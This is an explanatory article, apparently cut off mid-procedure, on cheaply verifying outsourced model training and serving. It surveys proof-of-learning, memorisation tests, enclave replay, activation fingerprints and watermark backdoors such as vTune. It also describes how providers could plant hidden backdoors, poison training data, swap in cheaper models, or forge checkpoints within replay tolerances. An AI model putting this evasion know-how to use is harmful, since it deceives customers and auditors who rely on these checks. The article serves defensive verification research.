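# Watermarks as a cheaper way to verify outsourced machine-learning computation

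## What a customer of outsourced machine learning needs to verify

In outsourced machine learning, one party pays another to train or run a model on hardware that the payer does not control. Few firms have the equipment and skill to train a large model, so a market has grown up to supply both. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lists Replicate, Together AI, Amazon SageMaker and OpenAI's fine-tuning interface among the available services, though OpenAI closed its self-serve version to new users in May 2026 and is winding it down. The customer receives a finished model, or sometimes only the model's answers, and cannot easily tell whether the provider did the agreed work. Repeating the work would settle much of the doubt, but it would cost roughly as much as not outsourcing it.

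A watermark, or mark, is a pattern that someone places in data, a model or the model's outputs so that the holder of a key can test for it. Several research groups have proposed marks as evidence about outsourced computation because testing for one may take only a few queries. How good the evidence is depends on what the customer wants to know.

### The firm and its 100,000 records

Suppose a firm has 100,000 records, each pairing a question about its products with a good answer. It sends them to a fine-tuning service, which trains an existing language model further on them. The firm then sends text to the new model through an interface and gets text back, but never holds the model itself. The firm is the customer and the service is the provider. The verifier, who checks the work, is either the firm or an auditor acting for it. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a non-profit or a competing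 provider could be the auditor.

A model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training changes the weights in steps. In each step, the provider runs the model on a small batch of records, measures how far its predictions are from the desired answers (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. With batches of 100 records, one pass through the firm's data takes 1,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a shortcut at step 300 affects every later step and the final weights.

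A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. To resume a run exactly, the provider must also save the training algorithm's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place reached in the data (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *ReplayAudit*). Inference means using the trained model on new inputs, which does not change the weights.

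### Six departures from the agreement

The provider delivers a model and perhaps a chart showing the loss falling during training. Xia and colleagues point out that neither proves the agreed training took place, and something quite different may have happened.

The crudest way for a provider to cheat is to do no training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that returns the original model unchanged, or makes small random changes to its weights so that the file looks different.

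A provider may also do only part of the training. It could use 10,000 of the firm's 100,000 records, or stop after 200 of the 1,000 steps. This is harder to notice because the model does improve, and the firm has no fully trained version to compare it with.

A provider may do all the training the firm paid for and also train on extra data. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up whose provider slips in examples that spread misinformation. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a related loophole in which a developer trains on the approved data, passes the check, then secretly continues training on scraped material and deploys that later model. Evidence that the provider used the customer's records does not reveal the extra training, because the provider did use those records.

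A hidden backdoor is a trained response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A provider can plant one by adding extra training data, and testing is unlikely to reveal it because the model behaves normally on nearly everything the firm is likely to try. For example, the start-up's model might push a political agenda on a few specific prompts. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) describes an older case in which a small trigger added to the picture made an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Cryptographers have also described backdoors designed to be undetectable.

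The customer also needs to verify that the model's weights haven't changed since delivery. Even if the training was flawless, the provider or an intruder on its servers could alter the model later, while the customer continues to trust its original tests.

The last departure happens at serving time, when the provider answers the firm's queries with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider both a smaller model from the same family and a quantised copy of the advertised one. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The provider can also swap models on only some queries, or recognise the prompts that auditors tend to use and send those to the genuine model. Some swaps are much harder to detect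 than others. Text classifiers that had told different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used them to separate full-precision models from quantised ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that test prompts can expose a 4-bit copy of a small model, but that success depends on both the prompts and the model.

The motives for cheating also differ. Skipping training, training on only part of the data, and serving a cheaper model all save the provider money. Planting a backdoor costs slightly more than honest work, so whoever does it wants something other than savings. Detecting cut corners and detecting sabotage therefore require different tests, and a watermark that works for one may be useless for the other.

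Xia and colleagues list seven families of deviation, including altered learning rates, manipulated randomness, and forged or rewritten training records. It is easier to check that a record is unchanged than that it is true, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) treats these as separate problems. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, can show that a stored checkpoint is the one the provider originally committed to. The hash doesn't establish that honest training produced the numbers in that checkpoint, so the paper's system re-executes parts of the computation to check.

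### Why two honest runs can disagree

A verifier can re-execute the training and compare the resulting weights with the provider's, but two honest runs may produce different weights.

Two training runs can produce different weights partly because training normally takes the records in random order. Srivastava and colleagues measured the distance between the final weights of pairs of models (the square root of the summed squared differences) and averaged it over ten pairs. The distance was 133.2 when the data order changed and 1.1 when only the type of graphics processor, or GPU, changed. The difference in data order is also easier to remove, because the provider can share the random seed that fixed the order.

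The difference in results between hardware types is small but hard to eliminate. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU types split them differently. *Verde* (2025) notes that even on a single device, arranging the same numbers differently in memory can change the order.

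The discrepancies build up over many training steps. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, the same seed and every setting for deterministic operation switched on. Runs repeated exactly on the same type of GPU but drifted apart across types. Even with a shared seed, a standard random-number function returned identical values on five GPU types only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, one of the five began to return different values from the rest. A computation can repeat on the same machine, which *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls determinism, without giving the same bits on different hardware, which it calls bitwise reproducibility.

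A verifier that compared hashes would therefore reject an honest provider whose GPUs differed from its own. Allowing some tolerance protects that provider, but a dishonest one could use the same tolerance to cheat. This has been a problem for proof-of-learning, in which the provider submits its checkpoints and data order as evidence of training.

Exact comparison can work. Srivastava and colleagues had the provider log certain rounding decisions for the auditor to copy, and obtained identical weights across all three GPU types. The library in *Verde* fixes the order of operations instead, and Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. But both sides have to prepare for this in advance, and the verifier still has to redo the steps with access to the weights, which the firm in the example lacks because it has only an interface. Zero-knowledge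 proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let the firm avoid redoing the steps but would require much more computation from the provider.

### What a watermarking scheme is, and what it was for

The definition that much of the later work builds on comes from Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. A watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms:

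- **KeyGen()** outputs a marking key *mk*, which stays secret, and a verification key *vk*.
- **Mark(*M*, *mk*)** takes a model *M* and returns a marked model.
- **Verify(*mk*, *vk*, *M*)** takes both keys and a model, and outputs 1 if it finds the mark and 0 if it does not.

In this construction, the marking key is a backdoor, a set of trigger inputs that each have a deliberately wrong label. The verification key is a set of cryptographic commitments, which fix the triggers and labels without revealing them. The Mark algorithm trains the model to give the chosen labels. The Verify algorithm opens the commitments and checks that the model gives the chosen label on all but a small fraction of the triggers.

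Adi and colleagues tested a watermark made of 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label, on a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. A model without the watermark gave the chosen label for 7% of the images, while watermarked models gave it for all 100. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, from 93.4% without the watermark to between 93.7% and 93.8% with it.

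Two of the paper's security requirements matter most here. *Unremovability* means that an adversary with limited computing time who holds the marked model and knows the algorithm cannot produce an equally accurate model that fails Verify. The time limit is necessary because anyone with enough resources can train a fresh model without the mark. *Unforgeability* means that an adversary who knows *vk* but not *mk* cannot produce a marking key that passes verification against *vk*. The paper also requires *correctness*, which means only that an honestly marked model passes Verify, not that anyone trained the model correctly.

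Adi and colleagues wanted to protect a seller whose buyers might copy a model and resell it. The owner marks the model, and the adversary wants the mark removed. In outsourcing, the untrusted provider does both the training and the marking, and a dishonest provider wants the mark to be present while it skips the rest of the work. Forgery in this setting means producing a mark that passes the test without doing the computation that the mark is meant to attest. The unforgeability requirement does not exclude this, because it assumes that the adversary does not have *mk*, whereas a provider training on marked records has the triggers somewhere among the 100,000 records.

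Adi and colleagues marked some models while training them from scratch and others by continuing to train a finished, unmarked model with the trigger images added. Both kinds scored 100% on the triggers. This lets an owner mark an existing model, but for a customer it means that a model can acquire the full mark at the end of training, whatever came before. The mark is good evidence that someone trained the model on the triggers. To conclude that the same party also trained on the other records, the customer needs a further reason, for instance that the provider could not tell which records carried the mark.

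Adi and colleagues designed their mark to be robust, meaning that it should survive changes to the model. A fragile mark should disappear or change when anyone alters the model. Gao and colleagues date the first watermarks for neural networks, used to prove ownership, to 2017, and the first fragile approach, used to check integrity, to 2019. The firm can use a robust mark as evidence of training, which should outlast harmless processing such as compression. To check that nobody has changed the weights since delivery, it needs a fragile mark that breaks at the slightest change, because a robust mark could survive tampering and falsely reassure the firm.

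A hash is often the simpler way to check a model's integrity when the verifier holds the weights. But a verifier who can only query the model through an interface cannot compute one. A hash also changes when someone edits a comment in the model's file, even though the edit doesn't affect what the model does.

### Reading the result of a test

A customer needs to know both the completeness and the soundness of a check. Completeness is the probability that honest work passes. Soundness is the guarantee that work departing from the agreement fails, except with small probability. Neither is enough alone, since a check that accepts everything has perfect completeness but no soundness.

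Most tests for a mark are statistical and work like a test for a biased coin. Someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it ten times and gets nine heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, ten contain exactly nine heads and one contains ten, so a fair coin gives nine or more heads with probability 11/1,024, about 1.1%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The test is one-sided because only a surplus of heads counts as evidence. The tester chooses a threshold beforehand, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

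Suppose a verifier uses ten trigger inputs, each with a label chosen at random from ten possible labels, and accepts a model that matches at least five of them. A provider that did no training returns a model that never saw the triggers. That model matches each label with probability 1/10, so it passes about 0.16% of the time, or once in 600 attempts. If honest training makes each trigger work with probability 9/10, independently of the others, an honest provider passes about 99.99% of the time, so the test has excellent completeness.

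That soundness figure holds only against a provider that never trained on the triggers. A provider that trained on 10,000 records might pass every time if those records included enough of the triggers, and the tiny p-value, though correctly calculated, would not rule out this case.

The meaning of a small p-value depends on the null hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the provider did not train on the customer's data, so a small p-value is a reason to accept the work. Cai and colleagues, who test which model answers the queries, take as theirs that the provider is honest, so a small p-value is a reason to accuse the provider. With a threshold of 5%, a customer using such a test would wrongly accuse an honest provider one time in twenty. A large p-value doesn't show that the provider is honest, because the test may be too weak to detect cheating. When Cai and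 colleagues ran a test of this kind on the smaller models in their study, it detected a quantised substitute less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is about the rate at which it would have flagged an honest provider.

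## What verification costs without a watermark

Several verification methods that use no watermark already need less computation than full re-execution. They replay a sample of the work or look for traces that honest training leaves behind, and some reduce the verifier's computation to a few per cent of the original run. A watermark would easily need less computation than full re-execution, but it also has to need less than these methods.

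The cost of verification without a watermark has four parts. The provider does extra work during the job, such as saving checkpoints, computing hashes or producing a proof. The verifier does some computation of its own. Somebody has to store and send the records. The provider may also have to disclose things it would rather keep private, such as weights or training code. Disclosure has no obvious price, but a company that sells access to a proprietary model may refuse a method for that reason alone. Most methods lower one of these costs by raising another, so a single percentage means little unless the reader knows which cost it measures.

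### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning (*Proof-of-Learning*, 2021) to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to let someone who spreads training over other people's machines check the results. The prover trains as usual but keeps a log of the weights at every *k*-th step, the list of records in each batch, a hash of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it.

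The verifier then works through four steps:

1. It checks the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. Otherwise a thief could present a stolen, finished model as a lucky starting point.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and sorts these distances within each epoch (one pass through the data).
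3. It takes the *Q* largest updates in the epoch. For each, it loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the *k* logged steps on the logged records, and arrives at its own version of the later checkpoint.
4. It accepts the log if its version is always within a distance δ of the prover's.

The verifier picks the largest updates to replay because honest steps tend to be small, so a forger's shortcut is likely to produce an unusually large one. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the same group's shorter account for general readers, reports that replaying the one or two largest updates per epoch was enough against the forgeries the group had considered.

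The tolerance δ is needed because two honest runs of the same training produce different weights. Jia and colleagues measured this difference on two image classifiers, each trained for 200 epochs, as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying one step gave a difference of 0.1% to 0.2%. Replaying a whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave 96% for the smaller classifier and 82% for the larger, so the replayed model was hardly closer to the original than an unrelated model would be. The verifier therefore has to restart often from logged checkpoints. Jia and colleagues set δ at about 1% of the distance between independently trained models.

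The less the verifier replays, the more checkpoints the prover must store. In an epoch of *S* steps, the verifier replays *Q* intervals of *k* steps each, a share of *Qk/S*, and the prover stores *S/k* checkpoints. The product of the two is *Q*, so for a fixed *Q*, halving the share replayed doubles the number of checkpoints. The classifiers had 390 steps per epoch. Storing one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers already do, makes 200 in all, but replaying even one interval per epoch then means repeating the entire run. Storing one every 39 steps cuts the replay to a tenth of the run and raises the number of checkpoints to 2,000. The firm with 100,000 records needs only one epoch of 1,000 steps, so ten checkpoints would allow a replay of one tenth. If its model has 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, those checkpoints would take up 160 gigabytes, not counting the training algorithm's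 running averages.

### How forgeries use the tolerance

Jia and colleagues argued that running gradient descent backwards, from finished weights to a plausible start, takes at least as much work as training. The published attacks don't need to do this, because the verifier tests only whether its replay ends within δ of the logged checkpoint. A forger can meet that condition without training the model.

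An attacker can invent a path of checkpoints that leads to the finished weights, then supply data to fit it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how an attacker can add slight noise to training records, or choose their order, so that a training step moves the weights in a chosen direction. The step only has to land within the tolerance around the invented checkpoint.

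Very small steps make this even easier. Suppose δ is 1. The forger places its invented checkpoints 0.5 apart and picks records on which the replay moves the weights by only 0.4. Even if the replay moves in exactly the opposite direction, it ends 0.9 from the logged checkpoint and passes. A relative tolerance prevents this. Choi and colleagues divide the error by the average length of the logged and replayed steps, which in this example gives 0.9/0.45, or 2, the worst possible score.

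Other attacks work because the verifier can replay only a small part of the training. Choi and colleagues explain that a prover that falsifies only a modest fraction of its checkpoints will probably escape detection, because the verifier retrains so few of them. A fixed rule such as "replay the largest updates" may make detection even less likely, since a forger can keep its large updates honest and falsify the small ones.

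Outsourcing changes which of these attacks matter. The customer supplied the records and can keep hashes of them, so it can detect a provider that adds noise to the data. The provider can still choose a convenient order for the records, or invent checkpoints that it expects nobody to replay.

### Testing what the model has just memorised

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal than proof-of-learning. They wanted evidence of exactly which data produced a model, even against a provider willing to use more compute than honest training requires. The provider gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the code and settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The verifier runs low-compute tests on every segment between checkpoints and retrains only a few.

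The first test checks the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. To make the seed, the provider hashes every record, combines the hashes with a short number it chooses, and hashes the result. Changing one bit of any record changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order, so the provider can't tailor the records or their order to weights that it will reach only later in training. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from the existing model, so the seed would set only the order.

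The second test uses a side effect of training. A model is temporarily better at records it has just seen. For a record *d* and weights *W*, the paper defines memorisation as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out records) − (loss on *d*).

This value is near zero on average for a record the model has not yet trained on. It jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the record, then fades. If the provider made up a checkpoint, the jump is missing, and the verifier can detect this by computing only some losses.

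The verifier can also use this jump to estimate how many records the provider skipped. It first finds the jump size that only 10% of the held-out records fall below. Far fewer of the records that the model trained on should fall below that threshold, perhaps 1%. If the provider skipped half of a segment, that half behaves like held-out data, so at least 5% of the segment falls below the threshold. Dividing the segment's share by 10% therefore gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped. In this example, the limit is 0.1 if the provider trained on the whole segment and at least 0.5 if it skipped half. The verifier can use high values to choose which segments to retrain, though a high value doesn't prove that the provider skipped anything.

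Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact data order. The memorisation jump appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia, and was clearer in larger models, though weaker towards the end of training. On GPT-2, they simulated a provider that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The test used 1% of the records and, when repeated with 20 random seeds, consistently separated even the 5% case from honest training.

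Extra data was harder to detect. When the simulated provider added 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% of computer code, the memorisation test showed no difference, because the verifier cannot test records it does not know about. But the distance between checkpoints spiked at that segment, and retraining it confirmed the mismatch. A modest addition within a few segments would pass both checks, and Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. The method can therefore help the firm detect that a provider used only 10,000 of the firm's 100,000 records, but not that it planted a few harmful examples.

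The paper puts the verifier's compute at "as little as 1.3%" of the original training run. That figure is a calculation and covers only the new tests. For each segment, the verifier samples records equal to 1% of the segment and computes four sets of losses: two for the segment's own records, using two checkpoints, one for held-out records, and one for records from elsewhere in the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step on the same record, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.33%. This excludes hashing and retraining. The full protocol retrains suspicious segments and some random ones, because a provider that added data to every segment would produce no unusual spike. GPT-2's run had 18 segments, so retraining one adds 5.6% and brings the total to about 6.9%.

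The check still takes little computation, but it requires almost total disclosure. The verifier sees the data, the weights and the code, and needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the check on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the disclosure. The provider commits to the data and the weights, then proves that training on the data by the agreed procedure produced the weights. ZkAudit, one of the systems that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, does this and also lets auditors later ask the provider to compute a function of the data and weights and prove the result. A customer could in principle use such a request to check whether particular records were in the data.

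This requires extra computation from the provider. According to the survey, proving a training run is substantially harder than proving a single answer because training is long, often random, and orders of magnitude more complex, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Kaizen, a 2024 system from Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, made proofs easier to combine across many steps. It takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per batch. At that rate, proving the firm's 1,000 steps would take 250 hours, even though VGG-11 is 800 times smaller than a model with 8 billion weights.

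Newer systems now handle language models, but with restrictions. VeriLoRA (2025) proves fine-tuning only for LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that recent proofs for inference, an easier problem than training, take thousands of times the computing resources of ordinary execution. It cites up to 15 minutes of overhead for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes an efficient proof of training for large language models, but its code is due for release only after peer review, so outsiders cannot yet rerun its measurements. Claims of large gains in this field should also be checked for their baseline, because a proof system can be many times faster than its predecessor and still take far more computing resources than the training it verifies.

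### Replaying blocks inside the provider's own machines

*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps the weights private by using a trusted execution environment, or enclave. An enclave is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with, and it can sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Whole models are too large to train inside an enclave, so AFTUNE trains on ordinary GPUs and afterwards replays small pieces of the training in the enclave.

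The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few consecutive steps. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer, so it commits to every block before it knows which ones the customer will choose. After training, the customer picks some blocks. The enclave loads each block's stored inputs, checks them against the hashes, recomputes the block, and reports only whether the result matches.

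This added between 11% and 36% to the training time of two language models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, with larger blocks adding less. In its lowest-overhead setting, Qwen3-14B needed 179 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training samples. If the firm's 100,000 records were of similar length, they would need almost 9 terabytes. Replay is slow because the enclave runs on an ordinary processor. One block in that setting took 122 seconds to check, slightly longer than the 115 seconds the GPUs took to train the model on all 2,048 samples. Several enclaves can check blocks in parallel without using any GPU time, but checking every block would take a long time or require many enclaves.

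Everything then depends on how many blocks the cheating touches. If the provider corrupts 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checks ten, each check misses with probability of about 0.9, so all ten miss about 35% of the time, and the customer catches the provider in the other 65%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies this reasoning to Llama-3.1-8B:

- A provider that skips half the steps faces a 99.3% chance of detection when the customer checks 5% of the blocks.
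- If the provider poisons 10% of the training samples, checking 20% of all blocks catches it only 35.9% of the time. Only the blocks that take in the data are affected, so a customer who concentrates on those needs to check just 10% of them for a 97.8% chance.
- If the provider alters 20% of the weights at a single step, the chance is 51.4% even with 30% of the blocks checked.

These are probabilities from a sampling formula that assumes the enclave recognises every corrupted block it replays. The tolerance for rounding error could make that assumption false, as it did for proof-of-learning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that planting a backdoor during training required changes to the weights orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. For inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changes no larger than the rounding error were often enough to alter an answer, so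 the paper recommends 32-bit numbers for inference.

### Replaying only the last layers

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, looked for backdoors planted through a small amount of bad data, which Choi and colleagues could not detect. In their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor checks individual steps during training. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, runs the declared batch, and updates only the last part of the model, chiefly the layer that turns the model's internal numbers into scores for the next word. The auditor then compares that layer with the trainer's.

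This works for a single step because the update to the last layer depends on the weights before the step, which both sides share. The auditor still has to run the batch forwards through the whole model, but it can skip most of the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each layer. The shortcut becomes unreliable after several steps because the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's have not. On Llama-3.2-1B, detection got worse as the number of steps between checks grew.

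This method saves less than the others. On one model, Falcon3-1B, checking a step was up to three times faster than training it. At that speed, an auditor who checked every step would spend at least a third of the training time, and would need the weights before and after each step. Checking random steps takes less time but gives less early warning.

When only the last layer was checked, poisoning 10% of a batch produced a clear shift in three of the four models tested. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only at 50%, yet 10% poisoning worked best on that model. The backdoor made it refuse 56% of legitimate requests when the trigger was present, against 16% to 43% for the others. Replaying a few more layers improved detection on Llama-3.2-1B. The method also caught trainers who added one to three undeclared steps, which moved the weights much further than a poisoned batch did.

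All of this was done on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, with the trainer and auditor using identical hardware. The protocol is also poorly suited to LoRA, which normally leaves the final layer unchanged, so the auditor has nothing to compare.

### Checking an answer costs less than writing it

Verifying a language model's answer can be faster than generating it. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model. A verifier who has the finished answer can feed in all 500 tokens at once and get the scores the model would have given at every position in a single pass. Both take a similar amount of arithmetic, but a GPU writing a single answer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. For a 140-gigabyte model, 500 passes fetch 70 terabytes, while one pass fetches 140 gigabytes. Busy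 providers already share each fetch among many customers' answers, which narrows the gap.

*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The fingerprint uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar outputs for similar inputs, to tolerate rounding differences between GPUs. The verifier runs the answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and compares fingerprints. In the paper's tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

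*TOPLOC* reports a more than 1,000-fold saving in storage compared with keeping the activations themselves. For computation, *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that the verifier can audit answers up to 100 times faster than the provider generates them. That project used untrusted volunteers' machines to generate text for training a reasoning model, and checked the text with TOPLOC. The verifier can reduce its computation further by auditing only random batches. Volunteers don't know in advance which batches will be audited, and they lose their reward for any that fail.

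Token-DiFR, from *DiFR* (2025), uses the answer itself as evidence instead of a fingerprint. Models usually pick each token partly at random, but a verifier that shares the provider's random seed can work out which token it would have picked itself. In the version the paper describes first, the software adds a seeded random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. The verifier then measures how far the returned token's total falls below the highest. Suppose its totals are 5.2 for "large", 5.1 for "big" and 2.0 for "green". The gap is 0.1 if the provider returned "big", which rounding could explain, and 3.2 if it returned "green". A substituted model produces more of these gaps than an honest provider, which produces few. On Llama-3.1-8B, Token-DiFR reliably detected every misconfiguration tested within a few thousand tokens. It works with unmodified vLLM, a popular program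 for serving models.

Both methods need a verifier who has the advertised model's weights and can run it. This is possible when the model is public. The firm in the example can't do it because only the provider has the fine-tuned model, so the firm would have to find an auditor whom the provider trusts with a copy.

| Method | Reported cost | What the verifier needs | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
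| Proof-of-learning | Replay of *Qk/S* of each epoch; *S/k* stored checkpoints per epoch | Weights, data, settings, comparable hardware | The replayed steps roughly match the log; published forgeries can pass |
| Transcript with memorisation tests | 1.3% of training by calculation, plus hashing and retraining | Weights, data, code, comparable hardware | The provider did not skip a large share of the records; small additions can escape |
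| Zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | About 15 minutes of proving per step for 10 million weights | The proof and the commitments | The committed data and procedure produced the committed weights |
| AFTUNE | 11–36% more training time; 131–304 GB per 2,048 samples; 21–122 seconds per block checked | An enclave at the provider; no weights | The sampled blocks are correct within a tolerance |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | At best a third of the training time for each step checked | Weights before and after the step, the batch, identical hardware | The last layers moved as the declared batch would move them |
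| TOPLOC | Up to 100 times faster than generation; over 1,000 times less storage than raw activations | The advertised model's weights and the provider's fingerprints | The advertised model produced the answer from the given prompt at the stated precision |
| Token-DiFR | One pass over a few thousand tokens | The advertised model's weights and the random seed | The tokens are consistent with the advertised model and settings |

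## Marks planted in the customer's data as evidence of training

The firm with 100,000 records can't see the model's weights, but it controls the data. It can add some records that teach the model an unusual, recognisable behaviour, then test for that behaviour after training with a handful of queries. Few checks are cheaper for the customer, but it is hard to work out how much training the behaviour is evidence of.

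### Known answers hidden in the job

Planting items to check outsourced work is an older idea than fine-tuning services. Around 2000, volunteer projects were splitting large computations among thousands of home computers, and The New York Times reported that some participants in the search for extraterrestrial signals were falsifying their results. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed catching such cheating with planted items called ringers.

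Ringers suit a search through a huge range of inputs. Suppose a supervisor wants to know which input produces a certain output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The supervisor gives each participant a range of inputs to try. Nearly all participants will find nothing, so a lazy one can report "nothing found" without searching. To prevent this, the supervisor picks a few random inputs from the participant's range, computes their outputs, and adds those outputs, called ringers, to the list of targets. The participant has to return the matching input for each ringer and can't tell the ringers from the real target.

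With ten ringers, a participant who searches half the range finds all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The supervisor computes the function only ten times to create them. A participant who knew there were ten could stop after finding the last one, saving about 9% of the work on average, so the supervisor should also hide the number of ringers.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* traces its spot checks back to this period, when known-answer tasks, or ringers, lowered error rates in volunteer computing with little overhead. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way, because finding nine ringers doesn't help a worker find the tenth, but a model that learns a behavior from a few records will show it on many others. The provider also sees all the training records at once and may be able to pick out the odd ones.

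### Testing whether a provider deleted a user's data

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, used planted backdoors for a different purpose, to check whether a company has honoured a request to delete data. European and Californian law lets people demand that a company erase their data, but someone whose photographs were used to train a model cannot easily tell whether the company removed them from training.

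In this scheme, each user who wants to verify deletion chooses four random pixels and a random label. The user sets those pixels to a fixed value in, say, half of their images, gives those images the chosen label, and submits all the images. A model trained on them learns to give that label to any image with the four pixels set. After requesting deletion, the user sends new images with the same pixels set and counts how often the model returns the chosen label.

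The null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data. The test's accuracy depends on *q*, the probability that an image gets the chosen label if the provider deleted the data, and *p*, the same probability if it didn't. On a set of handwritten characters with ten classes, Sommer and colleagues measured *q* at 11.0% and *p* at 95.6%. If the user sends 30 images and wants to accuse an honest provider at most once in a thousand tests, the user should make the accusation when ten or more images get the chosen label. An honest provider reaches ten about 0.095% of the time, while one that kept the data falls short of ten with a probability of about 3 in 10²².

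The gap between models trained on the marked data and models that weren't was narrower for text. The users replaced four of the last 15 words in news articles, and a model that had never seen their data still gave the chosen label 26.5% of the time. Thirty queries still reduced the chance of missing a violation to 6.6 in 10¹². These figures are for 5% of users marking their data, and the marks lowered the models' accuracy by well under one percentage point.

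Sommer and colleagues also tested a provider that tries to evade detection with Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. On the handwritten characters, *p* fell to 66.6% and the chance of a missed violation rose to about 5 in 100,000. The defence doesn't work on text.

They had to assume that the provider cannot tell who is querying the model. Otherwise the provider could keep a separate model for each user, trained without only that user's data. They suggest anonymous connections to prevent this. A fine-tuning customer cannot be anonymous, because the provider made the model for that customer and knows who is querying it.

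A customer can use the same backdoor to test whether training took place at all. Sommer and colleagues tell users to query the model soon after training to estimate *p*, and warn that a low estimate can mean either that the model didn't learn the backdoor or that the provider never used the data. The same ambiguity arises in outsourced training, though there a cheating provider wants the mark to remain in the model.

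Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) came closer to a training test in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, though they wanted to catch people who train on a dataset without permission. They query the model with each test record twice, with and without the trigger, and use a paired *t*-test to check whether the trigger raises the probability of the chosen label by more than a set margin. If it does, they conclude that the model was trained on the marked data. Because each record serves as its own control, a model that favours the chosen label with or without the trigger doesn't cause a false alarm. When the interface returns only labels, they use a weaker version of the test.

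### vTune step by step

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a check on fine-tuning providers and called it vTune. The customer's mark consists of a trigger, which goes at the end of a question, and a signature, which goes at the start of the answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. The customer shows a few of its records to a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and asks it to write a prompt for generating unusual text on the same subject.
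2. The customer gives that prompt to a second model, for instance Llama 3.1 8B, which generates the trigger until it reaches a minimum length and the signature until it reaches a minimum entropy.
3. The customer copies a small number of its records, usually 0.5% of the dataset. It adds the trigger to the end of each copied question and the signature to the front of each copied answer, then shuffles the copies into the original data.
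4. The provider trains on the whole set.
5. The customer sends about ten of the marked questions to the finished model and counts how many answers contain the signature.

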